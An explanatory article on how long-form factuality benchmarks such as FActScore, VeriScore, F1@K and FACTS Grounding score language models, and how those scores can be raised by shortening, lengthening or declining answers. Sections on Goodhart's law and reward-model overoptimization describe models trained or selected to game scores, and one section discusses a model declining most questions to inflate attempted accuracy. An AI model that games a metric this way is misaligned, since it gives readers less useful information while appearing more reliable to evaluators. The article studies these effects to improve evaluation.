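# How factuality benchmarks reward answers for being too short or too long

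## How long factual answers are scored, and why scores get gamed

Long-form factuality benchmarks measure how much of a language model's longer writing is true. A typical test item asks a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, for a few paragraphs about a person, place or idea. Most answers mix true and false statements, so a single verdict of right or wrong does not suit them. The benchmarks therefore split each answer into statements, check each one, and combine the results into a score that people use to compare models.

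Factuality scores change with the length of the answer. Scores based on the share of statements that are true tend to favour short answers, while scores based on how much of the subject an answer covers tend to favour long ones. A developer can raise either score by changing how much a model writes, without making the model more reliable. Researchers have been proposing fixes since 2023, but these also have drawbacks.

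### From an answer to a score

The usual procedure comes from the benchmark that Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FACTSCORE* (2023). They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure, and prompted three AI systems with "Tell me a bio of" and each person's name. They then used simple rules to remove replies in which a system declined to answer.

Human annotators then split each remaining answer into claims, each a single short, checkable statement (the paper's term is "atomic fact"). Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported material. To save time, the annotators corrected a draft list produced by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. A second group looked for each relevant claim in the English Wikipedia and labelled it Supported or Not-supported. Claims unrelated to the request were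 labelled Irrelevant and not checked.

The last step combines the labels:

- precision of one answer = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- FActScore of a model = the average of that precision over the requests the model answered

Every claim has the same weight here, so a person's profession counts as much as a minor award. The published percentages show that irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. 50.0% of ChatGPT's material was supported and it answered 85.8% of the requests, and dividing the first figure by the second gives its score of 58.3%. InstructGPT scored 42.5%. PerplexityAI, which could use a search engine, scored 71.5%, which is disappointing because it could have copied the right Wikipedia page.

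PerplexityAI also wrote the most claims per answer, 40.8 on average, against 34.7 for ChatGPT and 26.3 for InstructGPT. So a model that writes longer answers does not necessarily score lower when the models differ this much in other ways. Within each system's answers, though, precision fell from the earlier claims to the later ones. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because training text most often repeats the facts that come first in a biography, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake can lead to errors in later claims.

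Checking by hand cost about $4 an answer, so they also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to judge, one claim at a time, whether each is true or false. With the best variant for each system, the estimated score was within two percentage points of the human one. But the overall score can be accurate even when many individual judgements are wrong. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller model, but its mistakes leaned towards Supported and inflated the overall score, while the smaller model's mistakes roughly cancelled out.

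Later pipelines keep this structure but change individual steps. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several of them. SAFE checks each claim using web searches instead of Wikipedia, which FActScore used. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, so it can handle answers that also contain opinion or advice. VeriFastScore uses one small model trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly a single pass.

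AI companies use the procedure on their own products. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its model o3 list the relevant claims in each answer. Further copies of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, browsed the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. On FActScore's biography requests, OpenAI reports that 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 5.7% of o3's were wrong when the tested models could also browse (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). Without browsing, the rates were 3.7% and 24.2% (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*).

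Comparing those error rates with the scores from 2023 doesn't reliably measure progress, because the checker and its evidence have changed along with the models. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, also asked for biographies of FActScore's 183 people and compared the answers with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The best of their six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, got a precision of 14.1%. A 2025 Google model is unlikely to write biographies three times worse than InstructGPT did. Most of the failed claims were unsupported by the retrieved passages rather than contradicted by them. Precision depends on the evidence and the checker as well as the answer, so scores are comparable only when the evidence and checker stay the same.

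Splitting an answer into claims looks more reliable than checking them. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors reviewed 410 claims automatically extracted from 15 answers. They found that one misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without their context, and the splitter had missed three other claims. To test checking, OpenAI had people judge the same claims as a similar automatic grader, taken from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The people and the grader agreed 75% of the time, although when OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it mostly sided with the grader.

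### Precision, coverage and detail level

Factual precision, as FActScore uses it, is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims in the answer. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is how much of what a good answer should contain is present. Measuring coverage requires a standard for what belongs in the answer. Jafari and colleagues collect reference facts from outside sources and compute the share that the answer expresses.

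Detail level is the number of supported claims in an answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, prefer this count to plain length because a model can lengthen an answer with false claims, which add no information. Detail level is easier to compute because it needs no list of expected facts, but without such a list it measures coverage only loosely. An answer with fifty supported claims about an actor's minor roles has a high detail level even if it leaves out the film that made the actor famous.

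Two models with similar precision can give readers very different numbers of supported claims. In the automatic FActScore results, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small public models from 2023, both scored around 40%. But Alpaca averaged 17.4 claims per answer and Vicuna 45.6, so an average Alpaca answer had about 7 supported claims and an average Vicuna answer had about 18.

Precision can improve while answers give less correct information. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 9.6% of gpt-5-main's claims were incorrect, down from 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. Correct claims per response also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. By those averages, a typical answer lost a little under half an incorrect claim and nearly one correct claim. The error rate alone cannot show whether users benefited, so OpenAI deserves some credit for also reporting the number of correct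 claims.

Writing more does not reliably increase coverage either. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics that call for long answers, Jafari and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims for every reference fact and covered 44.4% of those facts, with a precision of 28.6%. GPT-4o mini wrote only 5.2 claims per reference fact but covered nearly as many of the facts, 42.6%, with a precision of 38.6%.

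An invented case makes the conflict easier to see. Suppose three models answer one biography request, and a checker produces these counts:

| Answer | Claims | Supported claims (detail level) | Unsupported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 30 | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |
| C | 80 | 52 | 28 | 0.65 |

Ranking by precision puts A first and C last, while ranking by level of detail reverses the order. Any of them could rank first on coverage, since the counts do not show whether the claims include what a reader would most want to know about the person.

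The best answer depends on what the reader needs. If each supported claim is worth one point to the reader and each unsupported claim subtracts *c* points, then A is worth 5, B is worth 24 − 6*c*, and C is worth 52 − 28*c*. C is best when *c* is below about 1.3, B is best between 1.3 and about 3.2, and A is best above that. A researcher who wants leads and will check every one has a low *c* and should take C. Someone who plans to paste the text into a funeral programme has a very high *c* and may want only the five supported claims in A.

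This is crude, because it treats all claims as equally interesting and ignores the time it takes to read eighty of them. But it shows that designers who rank these answers by precision are assuming, whether they mean to or not, that an unsupported claim does more than three times as much harm as a supported one does good. That may be right for medical advice, but it seems far too strict for a first look at an unfamiliar subject.

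### Goodhart's law and the length of an answer

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*).

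The goal is an answer that is true and useful to the person who asked, and the score is a proxy for that goal that people can compute. A proxy may track its goal well when nobody has tuned answers to raise the score, but stop doing so once developers start.

Precision is unusually easy to raise by shortening the answer. A model that writes answer B would need better knowledge, a better search tool, or a way of telling which claims are doubtful to turn six unsupported claims into supported ones. It may need only an instruction to be brief to raise its precision by cutting the answer to a handful of the safest claims. Chen and colleagues note that one correct fact and fifty correct facts both have perfect precision, but the single fact is far easier to produce.

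When a score counts content, writing more is an easy way to raise it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) acknowledges this for its health benchmarks, where a longer answer has more chances to meet the grading criteria, and warns that developers can use long answers to raise such scores artificially.

An easy way to raise a score matters only if a person or process exploits it. The most obvious case is deliberate gaming, where a developer knows the scoring formula and tailors answers to it. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that comment on program code, lists the tricks its designers expect, including flooding programmers with low-value suggestions. It argues that flooding lowers precision because programmers ignore such suggestions. This argument applies poorly to factual answers, where a trivial claim can be true and count as supported.

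Selection can favor short answers even when nobody on the team wants them. Suppose a team tries twenty prompts, or keeps twenty versions of a model, and ships the one with the highest score. If short answers score well, the winner will probably give short answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this kind of error to drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with skill, but imperfectly, and the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. The same work describes a worse version, in which strong selection reaches cases so unusual that the link between proxy and goal no longer holds. A one-sentence biography is such a case, since precision may be somewhat informative about quality among answers with thirty claims but almost uninformative among answers with one.

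In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that these scoring programs do the same job as evaluation metrics and share their weaknesses, including a tendency to score wordy answers higher. A flaw that makes a leaderboard less accurate can, in training, change how the model answers. When Chen and colleagues trained on factuality alone, for example, they got much shorter, less detailed answers.

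Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared selecting high-scoring answers with training a model to produce them. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large scoring model in place of the true goal and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores, either by generating many answers and keeping the top scorer or by using reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

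When answers were selected by an imperfect score, their true score followed the curve *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have drifted from the model's ordinary output, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and selection beyond that point lowers the true score. The curve was fitted on choices among up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results with 60,000. The experiment concerned general answer quality, so it gives no threshold for factuality scores, but it does show that a modest amount of selection on an imperfect score can help before more of it hurts.

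The damage depends on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the gap is independent of the goal and follows a bell curve, the proxy loses its value only slowly among top scorers, but when extreme gaps are frequent enough, higher scores can go with worse outcomes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. This fits the present problem better, because shortening an answer to raise its precision also removes information the reader may have wanted.

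## Precision alone rewards saying little

Factual precision is an average over claims, so leaving out the doubtful ones raises it. Suppose an answer has *n* claims and an expected precision of *P*, and a model could add one more claim with probability *p* of being supported. Expected precision would become (*nP* + *p*) / (*n* + 1), which is a change of

(*p* − *P*) / (*n* + 1)

Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be true than the answer's average claim. Of the three invented biographies described earlier, B has a precision of 0.80 and C has 0.65. A claim with a 75% chance of being true would raise C's expected score and lower B's, even though it would give the reader the same information in either one.

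A model can maximize its expected precision by stating only the claim it is most sure of. Suppose it can make four claims about a person, with probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 of being right. Expected precision is 0.99 if the answer contains only the first claim, 0.97 with the first two, about 0.95 with three and about 0.89 with all four. Adding claims to the surest one can never raise expected precision, and leaves it unchanged only if the added claims are equally certain.

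Most readers would want more than that. If *c* is again the harm of an unsupported claim relative to the value of a supported one, a claim is worth including whenever *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold depends on the reader, not on the rest of the answer. Under precision the threshold is *P*, which is equivalent to setting *c* to *P*/(1 − *P*), or 4 for an answer with a precision of 0.80 and 19 for one with 0.95. The more precise an answer already is, the more severely the score treats the next uncertain claim. It is hard to think of a reader who would want this, since a wrong date does no more harm when the other dates are right.

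When Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, they warned that a model that often declines to answer, or that "generates text with fewer facts may have a higher FACTSCORE", and they recommended publishing the share of refusals and the average number of claims next to the score. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England. It says that she was queen, that her father annulled his marriage to her mother, that she lost her place in the succession and that her half-brother took the throne. Its precision is high, but it doesn't explain how she became queen after being excluded from the succession.

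*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) produced a much more extreme case by accident. It applied five published training methods to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the results with VeriScore. One method, FAITH, uses short question-and-answer pairs, and the resulting model's biographies averaged 0.6 claims, against 27.6 for the original model. The FAITH model had the highest precision of the six models, 0.374 against 0.351 for the original, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Precision does not measure how many supported claims readers get, which fell from an average of 12 per biography to 0.4.

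Some of these short answers contain no claims, so their precision is zero divided by zero. Amatya and colleagues count it as 0. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general requests for factual information, this gave the FAITH model a precision of 0.101, compared with 0.618 for the original model. When they left out the empty answers, FAITH's precision rose to 0.781. The two FAITH figures imply that only about 32 of its 248 answers contained anything to check. The public FActScore program by Min (2023) leaves empty answers out of the average, so the response rate is worth checking before the score.

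### Why accuracy falls with length

A model can raise its precision by stopping early, because its later claims are usually less reliable than its earlier ones. Min and colleagues had already found that accuracy declines in the later part of an answer, and *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found the same in GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and other models.

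A decline within answers doesn't show what happens when the same model writes more, because the last sentences of a biography may cover harder material whatever its length. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, therefore varied the length directly. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of FActScore's 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The requests differed only in whether they asked for around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They checked each claim against a Wikipedia page, then ran a Google search if the page did not support it. On a sample of 786 claims, this checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore's checker.

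In the biographies, precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. These drops are small for a fivefold increase in length, but a developer can gain about four points on biographies just by telling the model to write 100 words instead of 500.

A longer answer can be more useful to the reader even though its precision is lower. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has almost five times as many supported claims as a 100-word one, and almost nine times as many unsupported ones. About 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words would be supported. Those words are worth having unless an unsupported claim does more than eight and a half times as much harm as a supported one does good.

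The checker may cause part of the measured drop. Longer answers contain more obscure details, and a search can miss the evidence for a true but obscure detail. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Zhao and colleagues used a different checker, so these rates don't apply directly to their results, but they suggest that some of the "unsupported" claims in long answers may be true but hard to verify.

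Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline, all on biographies. One is error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to others. They marked each claim as supported or unsupported and found that an unsupported claim made it slightly more likely that the next one was unsupported too (a correlation of about 0.1). They found no reliable link between claims further apart. They also made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The false sentences lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. Precision after that sentence barely changed, going from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence and from 90.8% to 91.2% across everything after the first.

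This rules out less than it seems to. A biography that gets an actor's birthday wrong can still be mostly right, but one that gets his profession wrong or confuses him with a namesake could be wrong throughout. Min and colleagues found errors of this kind in 2023. Their annotators marked 14.0% of InstructGPT's material and 8.3% of ChatGPT's as irrelevant, mostly because it built on an earlier unsupported claim.

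A second possible cause is the amount of text the model has already written and must take into account. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two parts and scored only the second, a 200-word account of the person's career. The first part covered early life or personal life and varied in length. When the early life section grew from 100 words to about 400, the precision of the career section barely changed, from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the personal life section grew from 150 words to 450, career precision rose from 92.49% to 92.79%.

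The remaining explanation was exhaustion of known facts, in which a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then falls back on things it knows less well. To test this, they compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words split equally between two topics. They pooled the answers so that both conditions had the same topics and the same number of words on each, and differed only in how much the model had to write about one topic at a time. Splitting the answer raised precision for every pair of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. Precision rose from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life.

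Exhaustion was the best-supported explanation because it was the only one of the three manipulations that clearly changed precision. It also fits the longer answers. The 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dates the start of his time as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh to February 2010. The 200-word version adds general praise and wrongly dates his promotion to 2009. However, the experiment involved only one model, and nobody could inspect it to see which facts it knew well.

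Other work suggests that running out of facts the model knows well is not the only reason accuracy falls in longer answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked models the same factual questions separately and in one long request. Almost all the models were more accurate when the questions came separately, and accuracy fell for items later in the request. The request fixed which facts the model had to supply, so the drop cannot come from the model moving on to facts it knew less well. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also finds that answers with more early errors tend to be less accurate later. The accuracy of the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the accuracy of the last ten claims, which is hard to reconcile with a link that fades after one claim. Longer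 answers also did worse at the same level of earlier accuracy, although the experiment did not control length directly.

The right fix for the model depends on the cause. If one error leads to others, breaking a long task into separate questions should help. If the model runs out of knowledge, it needs a search tool or the option to stop. Under all three explanations, though, the shorter answer tends to get the higher precision score.

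### Declining to answer

A model can also raise its score by refusing hard requests, since FActScore skips refusals. ChatGPT's precision ran from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Min and colleagues presume that refusals improved the scores of ChatGPT and PerplexityAI.

The effect is easiest to measure with short questions, where each answer is simply right or wrong. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, present a group of four factuality tests from Google. One of them, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory, such as the boiling point of a particular chemical. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. Attempted accuracy is the share it gets right among those it tries to answer. The results for four OpenAI models come to the following per 1,000 questions, where "other answers" are nearly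 all wrong but include a few that the automatic grader could not settle:

| Model | Correct | Other answers | Declined | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 570 | 411 | 19 | 57.0% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | 557 | 310 | 133 | 55.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 432 | 455 | 113 | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 160 | 164 | 676 | 16.0% | 49.6% |

o3 beats GPT-5 on accuracy because it gets 13 more questions right, but it also gives about 100 more wrong answers. A reader would prefer o3 only if they cared very little about errors (*c* below about 0.13), so attempted accuracy gives the more sensible ranking of these two models.

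GPT-5 mini declines two questions in three, yet its attempted accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5.1, which answers far more questions correctly. Among the 15 models tested, GPT-5 mini ranks fourteenth by accuracy and seventh by attempted accuracy. Whether declining so often is a fault depends on the reader. GPT-5.1 gives 272 more correct answers and 291 more wrong ones, so someone who minds an error about as much as they value a correct answer has little reason to prefer either model. Someone who can easily check the answers would be much better off with GPT-5.1.

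The rule for adding a claim also applies to attempting a question. An attempt raises attempted accuracy only when its chance of success is above the model's current attempted accuracy, which is 64% for GPT-5. Any chance above zero is enough to raise expected plain accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues note that guessing is the best strategy for that score. They also report F1, the harmonic mean of plain and attempted accuracy. F1 equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of questions and attempts, and an attempt raises it when the chance of success is above half its current value. GPT-5's F1 is 59.7%, so its threshold is about 30%. Ranked by F1, GPT-5 is ahead of o3, which scores 57.6%, and GPT-5 mini drops to thirteenth. A 30% threshold is equivalent to a penalty for each error of a little under half the credit for a correct answer, which is reasonable for trivia but too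 lenient for medicine.

A model can raise its attempted accuracy by getting more answers right or by attempting fewer questions, and readers need the response rate to tell which happened. Amatya and colleagues tested a training method called FLAME on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions. Attempted accuracy rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the share of questions the model declined also rose, from 81.2% to 85.1%, and the number of correct answers fell from 34 to 32.

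### A penalty for answers with few claims

The FActScore program includes a repair that the definition of the score lacks. By default it multiplies the precision of any answer with *n* claims, where *n* is 10 or less, by

exp(1 − 10/*n*)

and leaves longer answers alone. Users can change the threshold of 10 or turn the penalty off, and the program prints the score with and without it. Min equates ten claims with roughly two sentences. The penalty is mild just below the threshold and brutal further down: the multiplier is 0.89 for nine claims, 0.37 for five and 0.0001 for one.

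The program's code is the best source for anyone reimplementing the penalty. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same default threshold but prints the exponent as (1 − 10)/*n*. With that exponent, an answer with five claims would keep 17% of its precision instead of 37%, and the multiplier would jump from 0.41 at ten claims to 1 at eleven.

Answer A falls from 1.00 to 0.37 and from first place to last. The table adds two variations on A:

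| Answer | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Score with penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| A plus five false claims | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A plus five safe claims | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 80 | 52 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The second row shows a defect in the formula. The penalty counts all claims, supported or not, so adding five invented statements raises A's score from 0.37 to 0.50. For any fixed number of supported claims up to ten, the penalised score is highest when the answer has exactly ten claims in total, so adding a false claim to an answer with fewer than ten improves its score. Counting only supported claims in the penalty would fix this.

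The third row shows the more serious problem in practice, because it requires no false claims. A biography can reach ten claims with a name, a nationality, a profession, dates and places of birth and death, and a few well-known works. It then gets a perfect score and beats B, which has 24 supported claims. Beyond ten claims, the incentive is the same as without the penalty, and another claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average of those already included. The best strategy is therefore to give the ten surest claims, instead of only the surest one as it was without the penalty.

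The threshold is also the same for every subject, however little is known about it. If only six facts are known about a minor medieval bishop, an answer that states all six correctly scores 0.51, while an answer with ten easy, correct claims about a film star scores 1.00. Because the program drops refusals and empty answers from the average, a model that is sure of only one fact scores better by not answering than by stating it.

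Min expects the penalty to leave rankings unchanged unless a system consistently writes very short answers. That seems right for the models in the original comparison, which averaged between 17 and 61 claims per answer. The penalty would lower the score of the FAITH model, but of hardly any model that a developer would want to sell.

### Checking that the answer meets the request

Counting claims doesn't measure whether they answer the question. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses language models to judge that separately. Each of its 1,719 test items pairs a document with a request, such as for a summary or a comparison, and tells the model being tested to use only that document (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). The documents average about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and can run to 32,000.

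Two judgements then decide the result:

1. The eligibility check asks whether the answer meets the request. A judge model lists the instructions in the request, ranks them by importance, compares the answer with a baseline answer, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. An answer is ineligible only if all three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) report major issues.
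2. The grounding check asks whether the document supports everything in the answer that needs support. A single unsupported claim makes the whole answer inaccurate.

The benchmark counts an ineligible answer as inaccurate even if every word is true. A model's final score is the percentage of accurate answers, averaged over the three judges.

In one published example, a user asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter, based on a company's annual report. The ineligible answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report fully supports this, but the answer contains nothing the user didn't already know.

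The check lowered the average scores of the nine models tested by between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most, falling from 85.8% to 82.9%, and dropped from first place to second behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. No other model changed places. The gap between these two models was smaller than the margins of error both before and after the check, so their new order means little. The drops show how much of each score came from answers that were grounded but useless. That share was very small, but the models predate the benchmark, so their developers had no reason to train them to exploit it.

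The drops might have been larger with better judges. Jacovi and colleagues tested the eligibility check on 450 answers with known labels. Using its best prompt, each of the three judges labelled between 67% and 70% of them correctly. The published error rates imply that two thirds of the answers had the same label, so a judge that gave every answer that label would have been right 67% of the time. The check is made even more lenient by rejecting an answer only when all three judges agree. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove only the worst answers and keep the benchmark focused on grounding.

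The grounding check penalises long answers more than precision does, because one ungrounded claim fails the whole answer. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being grounded, an answer with ten claims passes 90% of the time and one with fifty passes 61% of the time, while their expected precision is identical. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, outputs with at least one hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, while those with none averaged 402. Of the longest fifth of outputs, 97% contained a hallucination. Length may not be the cause, since harder images may have led to both longer text and more errors, but a benchmark that fails an answer for one error will favour short outputs either way.

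In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues released a second version of FACTS Grounding. It keeps the test items and the general method, including the eligibility check, but replaces the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revises the prompt for judging grounding. They tested the change on 320 answers that people had rated. Counts worked out from the published rates show that GPT-5 caught 19 of the 68 ungrounded answers with the old prompt and 46 with the new one. But it also wrongly failed 69 of the 252 grounded answers, up from 18. A longer answer probably gives the judge more chances both to catch real errors and to flag false ones, which would strengthen the pressure to be brief. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Both judges are also among the models being tested, and Jacovi and colleagues had found that models rate their own answers about 3% higher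 than those of other models.

Neither version does much to penalize an answer that is adequate but thin. Suppose an annual report gives four reasons for a fall in revenue, with figures for each. One model names the two largest reasons in three claims, and another explains all four in fifteen. The judges are unlikely to all call the first answer's omissions a major issue, so it would probably be eligible. If each claim has a 98% chance of being grounded, the first answer counts as accurate 94% of the time and the second 74% of the time.

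## Adding a target number of facts

An answer can pass an eligibility check, or clear the ten-claim threshold in the FActScore program, and still contain far fewer facts than most readers would want. F1@K adds a target number of facts, K, chosen by the benchmark's designer. An answer gets full marks for coverage only if it contains at least K supported claims. Wei and colleagues introduced F1@K with SAFE and LongFact in 2024, and Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) made it the final step of VeriScore. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), which tests models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word, still reports F1@32 alongside precision.

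### The formula

For an answer with *T* claims, of which *S* are supported:

- precision = *S*/*T*
- coverage = *S*/*K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*
- F1@K = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage), or 0 if *S* is 0

The last line is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An answer with a precision of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.10 scores 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. The score therefore fixes the worst problem with using precision alone. With K at 20, a biography with only one true claim scores 0.10 instead of 1.00, so a model can't top the ranking with answers like the FAITH model's.

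Song and colleagues compute F1@K for each answer and then average the scores, so a long answer cannot make up for a short one. Suppose K is 24 and every claim is true. Two answers with 24 claims each average 1.00, while one with 12 claims and one with 36 average 0.83.

Several papers misprint the formula. Song and colleagues mistakenly divide by the number of claims when defining *S*, then divide by it again when calculating precision. As printed, their formula would give answer B from the running example a precision of 0.03 instead of 0.80. *S* has to be a plain count, as it is in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

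A different error would do more damage because the resulting scores look plausible. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) and *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) both print coverage as *all* claims divided by K, so false claims count towards the target. With K at 24, answer A scores 0.34, and adding six invented claims would raise the score to 0.46. The correct formula lowers it to 0.29. The penalty in the FActScore program has the same defect.

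Huang and Chen seem to have made the mistake in describing their score but not in calculating it. They report that GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 52.4 claims with a precision of 89.25%, against a target (K) of 100 claims. Those averages give a score of about 61.4 if only supported claims count towards coverage and 66.0 if all claims do. The published score is 61.59, which is close to the first figure.

### When another claim raises the score

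As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2*S* / (*T* + *K*)

If a model adds a claim with probability *p* of being supported, the expected score becomes 2(*S* + *p*) / (*T* + *K* + 1). The claim raises the expected score if *p* is above *S* / (*T* + *K*), half the current score. The same rule applies to F1 on the short questions of FACTS Parametric, with the number of questions in place of *K*.

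Answer B has 24 supported claims out of 30. With a target of 64 facts, it scores 48/94, or 0.51, and adding a guess raises its expected score if the guess has at least a 26% chance of being true. If the answer were scored on precision alone, the guess would need a chance above 80%.

F1@64 therefore scores B as if *c*, the relative harm of an unsupported claim, were about a third. In general, this implied value of *c* is *F*/(2 − *F*), where *F* is the current score, and it can't exceed 1. Until an answer reaches the target, an unsupported claim never lowers F1@K by more than a supported one would raise it, and adding any claim that is more likely true than false raises the expected score. A designer who thinks that a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a right one does good can't express this through K, except by setting K so low that nearly every answer passes it.

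Once an answer has K supported claims, its coverage stays at 1 and the score becomes 2*S* / (*S* + *T*), which rises and falls with precision. From then on, another claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being true is at least slightly higher than the answer's current precision. The required chance jumps when the answer reaches K. For example, if K is 24 and an answer has 23 supported claims out of 29, a guess with a 44% chance of being true is worth adding. If that guess turns out to be supported, the next one needs a chance of about 80%.

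Once a response contains K supported claims, adding more at the same accuracy neither raises nor lowers its score. For example, if K is 24 and 80% of a model's claims are accurate however much it writes, it scores about 0.62 with 15 claims and 0.89 with either 30 or 60. A developer can't know in advance which claims the checker will accept, so one who wants a high score has reason to make the model write too many claims rather than too few.

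Less accurate models have to write more to reach the target. To get 64 supported claims, a model needs 80 claims if 80% of them are supported and 128 if only half are. The 128-claim answer would contain 64 unsupported claims and score 0.67, well above B's 0.51.

F1@K is most permissive when a model knows nothing about the subject. An answer with no supported claims scores 0 whether it is a refusal or entirely made up, so a model that has never heard of a person can invent a biography without lowering its score. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, which has its own problems but avoids scoring them the same as fabrication. A benchmark that uses F1@K needs a separate test for whether models make up answers when they know nothing. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that asks about things that do not exist, where the ideal model declines to answer.

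### How K decides the ranking

The three invented biographies come out in a different order for each of these targets:

| Answer | Claims | Supported claims | F1@5 | F1@24 | F1@64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| B | 30 | 24 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| C | 80 | 52 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

A ranks first when K is 6 or less, B when K is 7 to 30, and C when K is 31 or more. At K = 5, all three answers have full coverage, so precision alone determines their ranking. At K = 64, none has full coverage, and C's extra supported claims outweigh its 28 unsupported ones.

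The ranking of the three answers earlier depended on how much a reader minds errors. Choosing K also decides how much errors matter, though less openly. A designer who picks 24 because it sounds like a reasonable number of facts for a biography has also decided that B's detail justifies its six errors and that C's detail doesn't justify its 28.

### VeriScore's comparison of 16 models

VeriScore, developed by Song and colleagues, uses a language model to go through the answer one sentence at a time, with neighbouring sentences for context, and extract only checkable statements about a single event or state. It then searches Google for each claim, and another model compares the claim with up to ten results. When three annotators compared lists of extracted claims, they preferred VeriScore's to SAFE's 93% of the time.

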